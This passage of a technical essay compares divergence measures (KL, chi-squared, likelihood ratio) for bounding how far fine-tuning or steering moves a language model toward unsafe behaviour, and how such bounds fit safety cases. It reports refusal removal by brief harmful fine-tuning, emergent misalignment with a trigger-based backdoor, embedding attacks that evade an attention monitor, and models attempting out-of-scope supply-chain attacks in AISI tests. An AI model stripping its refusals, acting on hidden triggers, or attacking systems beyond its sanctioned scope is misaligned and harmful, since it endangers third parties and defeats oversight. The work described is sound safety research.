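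His experiments gave mixed results. He trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks and compared them with agents that maximized a flawed reward. In one task, a hopping agent was meant to stay up and travel far but earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three tasks, but they beat imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, where the one using the top 1% did substantially better. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

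A cap on how much more likely each action can become also provides weaker protection when the agent acts repeatedly. If each of five successive choices can become ten times as likely, the whole sequence can become 100,000 times as likely, the same increase as in the opening example. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The largest ratio is also difficult to measure. Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling cap it by construction, but nobody can check every possible output of a trained network. Like KL, the largest ratio also ignores the ordering, so the harmless opening phrase in the earlier reinforcement learning example counts as 20 bits, more than the 16.6 bits for the catastrophic act.

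### Chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence is a compromise between KL and the largest ratio. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it as the average of q(x)/p(x) under q, minus 1. In the opening example, the catastrophic act contributes 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10, and the total is almost exactly 10. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) includes a factor of one half in its definition, which makes the total about 5.

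KL averages the log of the ratio, so it multiplies the act's small probability by 16.6 bits, while chi-squared divergence multiplies it by 100,000. Zhang and colleagues place these measures in one family, the Rényi divergences, which never decrease as a parameter called the order rises. In the opening example, the order-1 divergence is KL, at 0.0015 bits; the order-2 divergence is log₂(1 + chi-squared), at 3.46 bits; and the infinite-order divergence is the log of the largest ratio, at 16.6 bits. In their experiments, higher-order penalties kept the proxy reward better aligned with the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

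Chi-squared divergence limits how far any average can move. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the average of a quantity under q differs from its average under p by at most its standard deviation under p times the square root of the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of argument to bound the true reward from below. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

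true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)].

For a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 10, the proxy reward must rise by about 1.4 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement.

For the three policies in the earlier table, chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 billion as KL falls toward zero, so a chi-squared penalty would rule them out. The penalty would fail with an even heavier tail, because the inequality needs a finite standard deviation. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5, raising that probability to 10/t adds about 30 to the average, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100/√t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. A cap on the likelihood ratio still works here, since a non-negative error's average can't exceed the cap times its base average.

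Chi-squared divergence can also miss rarer acts. If the chance of the act had risen from one in a billion to only one in 100,000, the divergence would be 0.1, even though the act would be 10,000 times as likely.

Each remedy reduces usefulness somewhat, because a constraint that limits rare catastrophes also limits rare good answers. The constraints below are all just loose enough to allow a quantilizer that uses the top 10%. The table gives the highest rate each constraint permits for a catastrophic act that starts at one in a billion and for a useful answer that starts at one in 1,000.

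| Constraint | Catastrophic act, highest rate | Useful answer, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| KL at most 3.32 bits | 13% | 43% |
| Chi-squared at most 9 | 1 in 10,500 | 9.6% |
| Likelihood ratio at most 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

Likewise, the earlier model that learned to always reply in French has a chi-squared divergence of 1,023, about a hundred times the value for the catastrophe.

Huang and colleagues argue that the exchange is worthwhile when the reward model is unreliable. For rewards between 0 and R and a penalty of weight λ, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an output up to about e^(R/λ) times as likely. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight reduces this limit to roughly 1 + R/λ. If R/λ is 11.5, the limits are about 100,000 and 12.5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may become too cautious, and the best weight depends on quantities the developer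 doesn't know. Hsu and colleagues similarly conclude that when high-scoring answers are very rare, a cautious rule for selecting among samples, based on chi-squared divergence, makes poor use of extra samples because it seldom picks those answers.

In experiments so far, a chi-squared penalty has done modestly better than a KL penalty for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and judged it by a larger one, choosing the best penalty weight for each method. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The median score over five runs was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The difference is smaller than the variation among the KL runs, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent. The best chi-squared result beat the best KL result in three of four other simulated tasks,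 and KL did better in the fourth, a pandemic simulation.

Chi-squared divergence is hardest to estimate from outputs in the cases where it would be most useful. In the opening example, nearly all of the divergence comes from an act that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. About 90% of 1,000-task samples contain no such act and give an estimate near zero. A sample with exactly one gives about 100, ten times the true value. In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a separate network to estimate the divergence between the situations the two policies encounter.

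## Fine-tuning and steering that make a model less safe: where the divergence is measured

KL divergence can stay near zero when a catastrophic act becomes more likely but remains rare. It cannot stay near zero when unsafe answers become common. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's unsafe rate on a set of harmful requests from 2% to 60%. The binary KL between the two rates is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.02) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.98) ≈ 2.04 − 0.36 = 1.68 nats, or 2.4 bits.

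Total KL is never below the binary KL, so the KL(q||p) between the two models' complete responses to those requests must be at least 1.68 nats. A paper can correctly report the same rise with a KL of 0.05 only if it measured something other than this KL.

### What a smaller figure can mean

The figure may be an average per token. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the KL of a complete response is a sum over tokens:

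KL(q||p) = Σₜ E[KL(q(token t | text so far) || p(token t | text so far))],

where E averages over text written by the shifted policy q. Dividing 1.68 nats among hundreds of tokens makes it look negligible. The figure may also put the two policies in the opposite order, or cover other prompts as well. The table gives the smallest value of each figure that is consistent with a rise from 2% to 60%.

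| Reported figure | Smallest possible value, nats |
|---|---|
| KL(q\|\|p) per response, same requests | 1.68 |
| KL(p\|\|q) per response, same requests | 0.81 |
| KL(q\|\|p) per token, 100-token responses | 0.017 |
| KL(q\|\|p) per token, 750-token responses | 0.0022 |
| KL(q\|\|p) per response, when one prompt in 1,000 is such a request | 0.0017 |

In the last row, the model behaves exactly as before on the other 999 prompts. A developer who averages KL over ordinary user traffic could therefore miss a model that now complies with most harmful requests.

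The sum over tokens gives KL(q||p) only if q generated the preceding text. Some researchers compare two models along responses generated by a third. Their values show where in a response the two models differ, but they don't add up to the KL between the models. Only the first token's value doesn't depend on which model generated the response, because no earlier response text precedes it.

The check also relies on the unsafe rates coming from samples of the same distributions used to compute the KL divergence. Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Raising a token's probability from 49% to 51% can then make it the top choice and change the whole response, so the unsafe rate can jump sharply with almost no KL divergence.

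When unsafe responses are ranked above safe ones, a rise in the rate of unsafe responses from 2% to 60% corresponds to a mean optimization power of 3.4 bits. Optimization power has no natural per-token value, because a single token is rarely harmful or harmless by itself.

### Why refusals are cheap to remove

Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, so undoing it requires little change to later tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the original models on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained models began more than 96% of their responses with a stock refusal such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

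The original Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the original Gemma model, which also had no safety training, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models usually continued a refusal once it had been started for them.

Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making refusal openings more likely. If the model still continued from any given opening as it did before, all of the KL divergence would come from the opening, as it did from the stock phrase in the earlier reinforcement learning example.

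Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and original models at each token position of harmful answers and found that it was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. They wrote that training had spent most of its KL "budget" on those first tokens, borrowing the term from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because another model had written the harmful answers, these values show where the two models differ but don't give a KL per response.

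They also suggest why training methods allow this. People who write example responses don't naturally write one that begins to help with a harmful request and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses. Once those nearly always open with a refusal, training rarely reaches the text that would follow a harmful opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how models learn. Autoregressive consistency is its term for a model's tendency to continue a response the way it began. In supervised training, the push on the correct token's raw score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If, before training, a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1% and a later word 99%, the push is 0.99 on the first word and 0.01 on the later one.

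Their theorem makes this precise for the start of training. If the model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is at most a constant times √(2ε). They reach a similar conclusion for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Real models meet the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in two Llama models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. The probabilities rose sharply after the opening, then levelled off around 0.5 rather than near 1. At p = 0.5, the push is still half its maximum, so the mechanism can explain why later tokens change less, but not why they would hardly change at all.

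Consistency makes harmful answers easy to restore for the same reason. Suppose a safety-trained model complies with a harmful request 1.5% of the time and, once it starts, continues as the model did before safety training. Making it comply every time requires −ln 0.015 = 4.2 nats of KL divergence, whether the answers are 50 tokens long or 500. If safety training had also cut the probability of each of 200 harmful tokens by a tenth, the same change would require 25.3 nats.

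Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and showed how quickly the shift can happen. The unsafe rates below are theirs, and the other columns are calculated from them, with the safety-trained model as the base policy.

| Training updates | Unsafe rate | Least KL(q\|\|p) per response, bits | Mean optimization power, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 0.61 | 1.36 |
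| 4 | 76.4% | 3.85 | 4.63 |
| 6 | 87.9% | 4.80 | 5.33 |

Six updates are very few for a shift of nearly five bits. The researchers also measured KL at each token of the fine-tuned model's own responses, with that model as the first argument, so the values could be added to give a KL per response. Divergence was again largest at the first few tokens.

Safety training can reach deeper than the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased its divergence from the original model at later tokens and often made it more robust. They also found that penalizing changes to the first tokens during later fine-tuning helped a model keep its safety training. A limit on KL may therefore protect refusals better if it is strictest at the first tokens.

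*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training has a deeper effect when the examples are presented in stages. It measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

### Steering toward harmless goals

A developer can weaken a model's refusals without training on anything harmful. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it writes, without changing its weights. They used harmless instructions to derive one vector to reduce needless refusals and another to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format.

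Both vectors had their intended effects. The first reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals on 100 harmless requests from two to none, and the JSON vector raised the share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's outputs that were valid JSON from 61% to 74%. But on 400 harmful requests, the first vector raised Llama-3's unsafe rate from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2's from 0% to 11.5%.

For Llama-3, the rise requires a KL divergence of at least 1.23 bits per response to the harmful requests. The intended change, cutting refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, requires only 0.03 bits. By this measure, the side effect was about 40 times as large as the intended change.

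Llama-2 initially gave no unsafe answers to 400 requests. A model with a true unsafe rate of 0.75% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Starting from 0.75%, the rise to 11.5% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.31 bits. If the starting rate were exactly zero, this floor would be infinite.

Xiong and colleagues measured KL token by token and found that it peaked in the opening tokens, especially on harmful requests, then quickly settled at a lower level. This fits their explanation that steering makes the model less likely to begin with a refusal. But they measured it on 125 harmful responses written by Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the later values reflect how the steered model would continue answers it didn't write.

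They also tested the steered models with automated attacks that keep rewriting a request until the model complies. The success rate of one such attack on Llama-2 rose from 77% to 95% with the vector meant to reduce refusals. The 2-to-60-percent check doesn't apply here because the attack adapts its requests to each model. The two rates therefore come from different prompts, and part of the increase may be due to the prompts rather than the policy.

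### Whether an unaimed push counts as selection

Nobody selected these vectors to cause harm, but both measures show a shift toward it. The KL divergence is at least 1.23 bits, and Llama-3's mean optimization power toward unsafe answers rises from 0.11 bits before steering to 2.17 bits after. These numbers would be the same if an attacker had chosen the same vector to cause harm.

This is reasonable if the question is how much more dangerous the model has become, but misleading if "optimization" implies that something was searching for harmful outputs. Determining whether there was such a search requires evidence about how the vector was produced, such as whether the developer would have chosen a different vector that kept the unsafe rate at 2%. In this case, the developer would presumably have been glad to choose one.

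Steering made the model more willing to comply, including with harmful requests. Comparing a ranking by compliance with a ranking by harm can still help separate the intended effect from this side effect.

A preliminary experiment by Xiong and colleagues suggests that some of the side effect was unnecessary. A vector they derived from a mixture of harmless and harmful requests had a weaker side effect and kept the benefit on harmless requests. In Garrabrant's terms, some of the original vector's divergence was wasted motion relative to the developer's goal, although that part mattered most for safety.

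### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, and asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

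Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the assistant's apparent intent to deceive the user seems to have mattered.

If the original model's true rate was one in 1,000, the rise to 20% requires at least 1.3 bits of KL per answer to those eight questions. Mean optimization power toward misaligned answers is 2.0 bits. A KL measured on coding prompts would not determine either value, because it would measure how the model's code had changed.

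Another of their experiments shows how much the measured KL can depend on the choice of prompts. They trained a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. With the trigger, the model gave misaligned answers to the main questions about half the time. Without it, the rate was below 0.1%. If the starting rate was one in 1,000, raising it to about half requires about 4 bits of KL. KL measured only on prompts without the trigger might be close to zero.

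Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked why such models don't learn only the narrow task. They fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on other subjects. Mixing in good advice on those subjects didn't work, but they succeeded by adding a penalty on KL divergence from the original model on prompts from other subjects.

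The narrow model was less stable than the generally misaligned one. Random changes to its learned parameters reduced its performance on the training task more, and it drifted toward general misalignment when training continued without the penalty. The generally misaligned model also fit the medical examples better for a given size of change to the weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards fit to the training examples and does not penalize KL on other prompts. A general change can therefore be easier to learn than a narrow one, even though it moves the policy further over the full range of questions. The KL penalty worked because the researchers applied it to the topics they wanted to protect, so they had to know those topics in advance.

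### A small KL on training prompts

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) explains why a small KL during training doesn't limit the unsafe rate in ordinary chat. The researchers tried several ways of making VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned for reasoning, safer. They placed a safety instruction before each request during training but removed it for testing, because users of an open model may not include one.

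One method was GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, with a KL penalty. The logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. If that were the KL per response on the test prompts, the unsafe rate could rise from the initial 15.4% to at most 17.7%. But responses averaged roughly 750 to 790 tokens during training, so the KL per response could have been as high as about 1.5 nats, which would allow an unsafe rate above 90%.

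Even this looser limit doesn't apply, because the logged KL was measured on responses given with the safety instruction. A policy could have zero KL on the training prompts, matching the original exactly whenever the instruction is present, and still comply with every harmful request when it is absent.

Latif and colleagues express the same point with a formula for small changes to the weights:

average KL on training prompts ≈ ½uᵀFu.

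Here u is the change in the weights, and F is a matrix that measures how strongly each direction of change affects responses to the training prompts. The weights can move far in a direction that barely affects those responses while KL on the training prompts stays small, but the same movement may strongly affect responses to other prompts. To limit the unsafe rate in ordinary chat, a developer would need to measure KL in ordinary chat, without the instruction.

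The logged value is also an imperfect estimate of KL(q||p). Its formula averages to KL(q||p) when tokens are sampled from the policy itself, but the training run used sampling settings that favored likely tokens and then scored those tokens with the unadjusted probabilities. Latif and colleagues therefore treat the value as a diagnostic.

The unsafe rate after GRPO was 15.2%, a change well within the uncertainty, so the run shows that there was no guarantee against a rise, but not that a rise occurred despite a small KL. Latif and colleagues' method, which penalizes the distance the weights move instead of KL, lowered the rate to 9.9%. The two runs used different training data and numbers of samples, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty works better.

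They also found that greedy evaluations were unstable. The GRPO model's unsafe rate was 3 percentage points above the original model's in one evaluation and 5.5 points below it in another with the same models and recorded settings. Tiny numerical differences probably caused this by changing one token partway through a response. The main results therefore use eight sampled responses per prompt.

They also made a comparison that needed no training, running four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode off and on, using the same weights within each size. At every size, final answers were unsafe more often with thinking on, though the difference was only borderline significant for the largest model. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8%, a binary KL of 0.03 bits. The KL between complete outputs would be far larger because only the thinking mode writes out its reasoning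 first, and most of that KL would be unrelated to safety.

Another weakness of optimization power is that it depends on who judges the responses. Latif and colleagues had three AI judges rate responses from the OLMo 3 base model and from a version trained with reinforcement learning. The unsafe rate rose from 50% to 67% by one judge's ratings and fell from 28% to 21% by another's. Mean optimization power toward harm therefore increases under the first judge's ordering and decreases under the second's. The KL divergence between the two policies doesn't depend on the judge, and each judge's pair of rates gives a valid lower bound on it when the responses are sampled.

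### Where KL does predict side effects

KL on training prompts can still help predict behavior on other prompts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. At similar levels of success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did. Regardless of the training method, the KL between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot.

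A quadratic curve in KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% for language models. The researchers also constructed supervised training labels that solved the image task with as little KL as possible, and a model trained on them forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the amount of divergence matters more than the algorithm. Reinforcement learning appears to diverge little here because it is compared with supervised fine-tuning. It diverged much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain.

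These results are the best evidence in this area for using KL as a general warning signal. But they show a tendency across training runs rather than a bound, so exceptions are possible. They also concern broad abilities, which draw on many parts of a model's behavior and may suffer from almost any large change. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a response, so a much smaller and more specific change can remove it.

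Training that produces a smaller KL divergence can still make a model more harmful. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that harmful reinforcement learning produced less measured KL than harmful supervised fine-tuning, but more harm.

The GRPO run by Latif and colleagues may also be an exception for abilities. Its logged KL was small, but the model solved 176 of 200 math problems, compared with 186 for the original, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The GRPO model gave no final answer to 14 of the 16 problems that only the original solved, so its lower score may reflect a failure to finish answers more than a loss of math ability.

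## A safety-case claim about elicitation effort, stated in each measure

The fine-tuned and steered models were already less safe when researchers measured them. Before releasing a model, however, a developer has to argue that it is still far from unsafe behavior. This argument can form part of a safety case, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as "a structured argument that an AI system is safe" in a particular training or deployment setting.

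AISI has published a template for "inability" arguments, which aim to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability such as attacking computer systems. It has also published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Both need evidence that a behavior doesn't occur. Nobody can read every possible output, so much of the evidence comes from testers trying hard to elicit the behavior and failing. The argument is that so much effort would have succeeded if the model had been close to producing the behavior.

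But neither optimization power nor KL divergence measures effort, so hours of failed testing don't automatically translate into a distance. Random sampling is one kind of effort that can be converted into a probability.

### Ten thousand clean samples

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 responses from a model on a stated distribution of prompts and finds none that are unsafe. If the unsafe rate were a, the chance of this result would be (1 − a)^10,000. That chance is 5% when a is 0.0003 and lower for any higher rate, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is at most 0.0003. If that bound holds and unsafe outputs are ranked above safe ones, an unsafe output has an optimization power of at least −log₂ 0.0003, or 11.7 bits.

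In general, n clean samples limit the rate to about 3/n, which puts unsafe behavior at least log₂(n/3) bits away.

| Clean samples | Highest unsafe rate, 95% confidence | Least distance, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 11.7 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 18.3 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 29.9 |

Raising the confidence level to 99% reduces the distance a developer can claim by only 0.6 bits. But each additional bit of distance requires twice as many samples, so sampling cannot rule out very rare behavior. The policy in the earlier example that commits a catastrophic act once in 10,000 tasks would pass a 10,000-task test 37% of the time. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion clean tasks.

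Long tasks are much more expensive to sample than single answers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to take control of a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million, and the roughly three million runs needed for 20 bits would cost over $500 million.

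The calculation also assumes the samples are independent. Suppose testers run each of 100 scenarios five times and all 500 runs are clean. If the runs were independent, the distance would be at least 7.4 bits. But if the scenario alone determines whether the model misbehaves, the testers have only 100 independent samples, and the lower bound drops to 5.1 bits.

A developer can support a claim of a larger distance by sampling where unsafe behavior is most likely. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 in ordinary use is a harmful request, and the model is never unsafe on the others. Then 10,000 clean responses to harmful requests limit the unsafe rate in ordinary use to 0.0003/1,000, a distance of at least 21.7 bits. The extra 10 bits depend entirely on the assumption that the other 999 prompts are safe. Emergent misalignment, in which models give harmful answers to innocent questions, is a reason to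 doubt that assumption.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to sample

A safe response looks the same whether the chance of an unsafe one was 10% or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that prompt shows the unwanted behavior. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful sentence, even if that sentence never appears during the test.

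The highest elicitation probability among a set of prompts tends to rise as the set grows. Jones and colleagues forecast this rise with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line relating these ten scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer prompts.

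For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The method assumes that it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, which gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top prompt in 100,000.

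The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The targets were two Claude models and the base models they came from. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

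| Quantity forecast | Average error, bits | Error of simpler method, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 2.5 to 2.8 | 11.0 to 13.4 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 4.3 | 8.3 |

The paper gives these errors in powers of ten, each equal to 3.3 bits. The simpler method fits a normal curve to all the scores, so it depends mostly on ordinary prompts rather than the most dangerous ones. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are the worse mistake in a safety case because they make a model look safer than it is.

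The last row of the table is the most relevant to a safety case because it covers the whole set of prompts. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful output could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one.

Most of these tests counted only one exact sentence, so they missed responses that gave the same instructions in different words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

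The method also worked for requests not designed as attacks. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in a real task.

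Jones and colleagues name Wu and Hilton (2024) as the closest earlier work. Wu and Hilton forecast how often one specific token would be a model's most likely output over an artificial distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues extended the approach to broader kinds of behavior.

The forecasts reach at most three powers of ten beyond the test, or about 10 bits. If they worked equally well from a larger starting sample, they could extend the 11.7 bits from 10,000 clean samples to nearly 22, but with an average error of several bits. They also depend heavily on which ten prompts score highest, and they assume that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release, which is false for an attacker who learns from each failure.

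### The unsafe rate a KL budget permits

KL divergence can extend a safety case to later versions of the model. Suppose a developer has drawn 10,000 clean samples from a model p and then fine-tunes it into q. The developer needs to know how far q can move from p before the original argument fails.

Because total KL is never below the binary KL, the highest unsafe rate b that a budget of 5 nats permits is the solution of

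b ln(b/0.0003) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/0.9997) = 5.

The solution is about 69%, at which the first term is 5.34 and the second is −0.36. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| KL(q\|\|p) per response, nats | Highest unsafe rate permitted |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 8.1 | 100% |

A KL budget of 8.1 nats, or 11.7 bits, is large enough to include even a model that is unsafe every time. This budget equals the distance in optimization power. But to guarantee an unsafe rate below 1%, the developer needs to keep the KL below about 0.025 nats.

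Real training often goes far beyond that. The reinforcement learning runs described earlier typically reached about 10 nats before their gains reversed, and one summarization policy reached 250. Even the reasoning model with a small logged KL per token could have moved 1.5 nats per response, enough to allow an unsafe rate of 25%. For a 500-token response, a budget of 0.025 nats allows only 0.00005 nats per token, about one-fortieth of the highest value logged in that run.

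Testing the original model p more improves the guarantee only slowly. Three million clean samples would limit p's unsafe rate to one in a million, but a shift of 5 nats could still raise the new model's rate to 41%, and guaranteeing a rate under 1% would still require a shift below 0.08 nats. Testing the new model q directly is much easier, since 300 clean responses limit its unsafe rate to 1%, whatever its KL divergence from p.

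The limits in the table are for the worst possible policy at each KL. Ordinary training is not aimed at finding that policy, but an attacker who fine-tunes the model has reason to seek it. In the experiment described earlier, six fine-tuning updates were enough to make Llama-2-7B-Chat unsafe most of the time.

### KL divergence as a safety score

*Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026) proposes using KL divergence to compare how safe models are. In its setup, an attacker slightly changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input text inside the model. The measure is the largest KL divergence the attacker can cause between the next-token probabilities with and without the attack, and a smaller value counts as safer.

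The attacker must keep the total squared size of the changes within a fixed limit and avoid setting off a monitor that measures how widely the model spreads its attention (the weights it gives to different parts of the input). Nguyen and Zhu prove that the KL is at most a constant times the squared change in the model's internal representation, so halving that change reduces this upper bound to a quarter.

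They tested two small early models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, on ambiguous sentences ending in "because it is", which the models had to complete with an adjective from a list. One attack changed GPT-2's prediction about a restaurant from "open" to "closed". Several attacks with a large effect on GPT-2 came close to the monitor's limit or stayed within it, but many of the strongest attacks on GPT-Neo-125M exceeded it.

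Another successful attack changed the description of a gate from "open" to "unlocked". Worst-case KL counts this harmless change as a loss of safety because KL does not rank outputs by how unsafe they are. A model that gave the same dangerous answer to every input would have a worst-case KL of zero, the best possible score. Worst-case KL measures stability under attack, which is useful only if the model's normal behavior is safe.

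A per-token KL limit could still contribute to a safety case that also includes an unsafe rate. Suppose no attack within the budget could move any next-token distribution by more than 0.05 nats, whatever text came before. The distribution over 100-token responses could then move by at most 5 nats. Combined with 10,000 clean samples, this would limit the unsafe rate under attack to 69%, so the per-token limit would have to be much smaller to be useful.

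### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

A test published by AISI in September 2026 shows how easily a distance in bits can be misread. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) studied whether OpenAI's models would attack outsiders while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target uses.

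The team ran each of 100 simulated scenarios five times. Each scenario specified the networks the model was allowed to attack. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and internet access appeared to be available. Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the tests affected no real systems. The team switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity.

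The most serious outcome was an attempt to deliver malicious code to an open-source project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. If these attacks rank above all other outcomes, their optimization power is 1.8 bits for Astra and 4.0 bits for Sol. Astra therefore needs 2.2 fewer bits of optimization than Sol to reach this behavior in these scenarios.

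Sol is an earlier release, not a known starting point for Astra's training, so the 2.2 bits do not measure how far training pushed a policy toward harm. The binary KL between the two models' rates is 0.36 bits. It measures how much evidence the outcome of one Astra run gives, on average, that the run came from Astra and not Sol, but it does not measure what training changed.

The rates also combine willingness with ability. Many runs ended because the model couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA or obtain a disposable email account. A more capable model equally inclined to attack would get further and have a higher rate. Souly and colleagues add that longer runs might have produced more attacks from every model.

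Ten of the 100 scenarios were ones that had most often led Astra to break the rules in early tests. Including them raises its overall attack rate slightly. Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs on those ten. If the 29.2% covers all 500 planned runs, Astra attacked in about 27% of runs on the other 90 scenarios.

For the same ten scenarios, the team added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49, and the distance rose from 0.9 to 3.6 bits. This 2.7-bit increase was larger than the difference between the two models, even though Astra had not changed.

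A later AISI study used 100 similar scenarios and added models from Anthropic. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report these rates for the same outcome:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Optimization power, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 3.8 |
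| Opus 5 | 1% | 6.6 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 8.4 |

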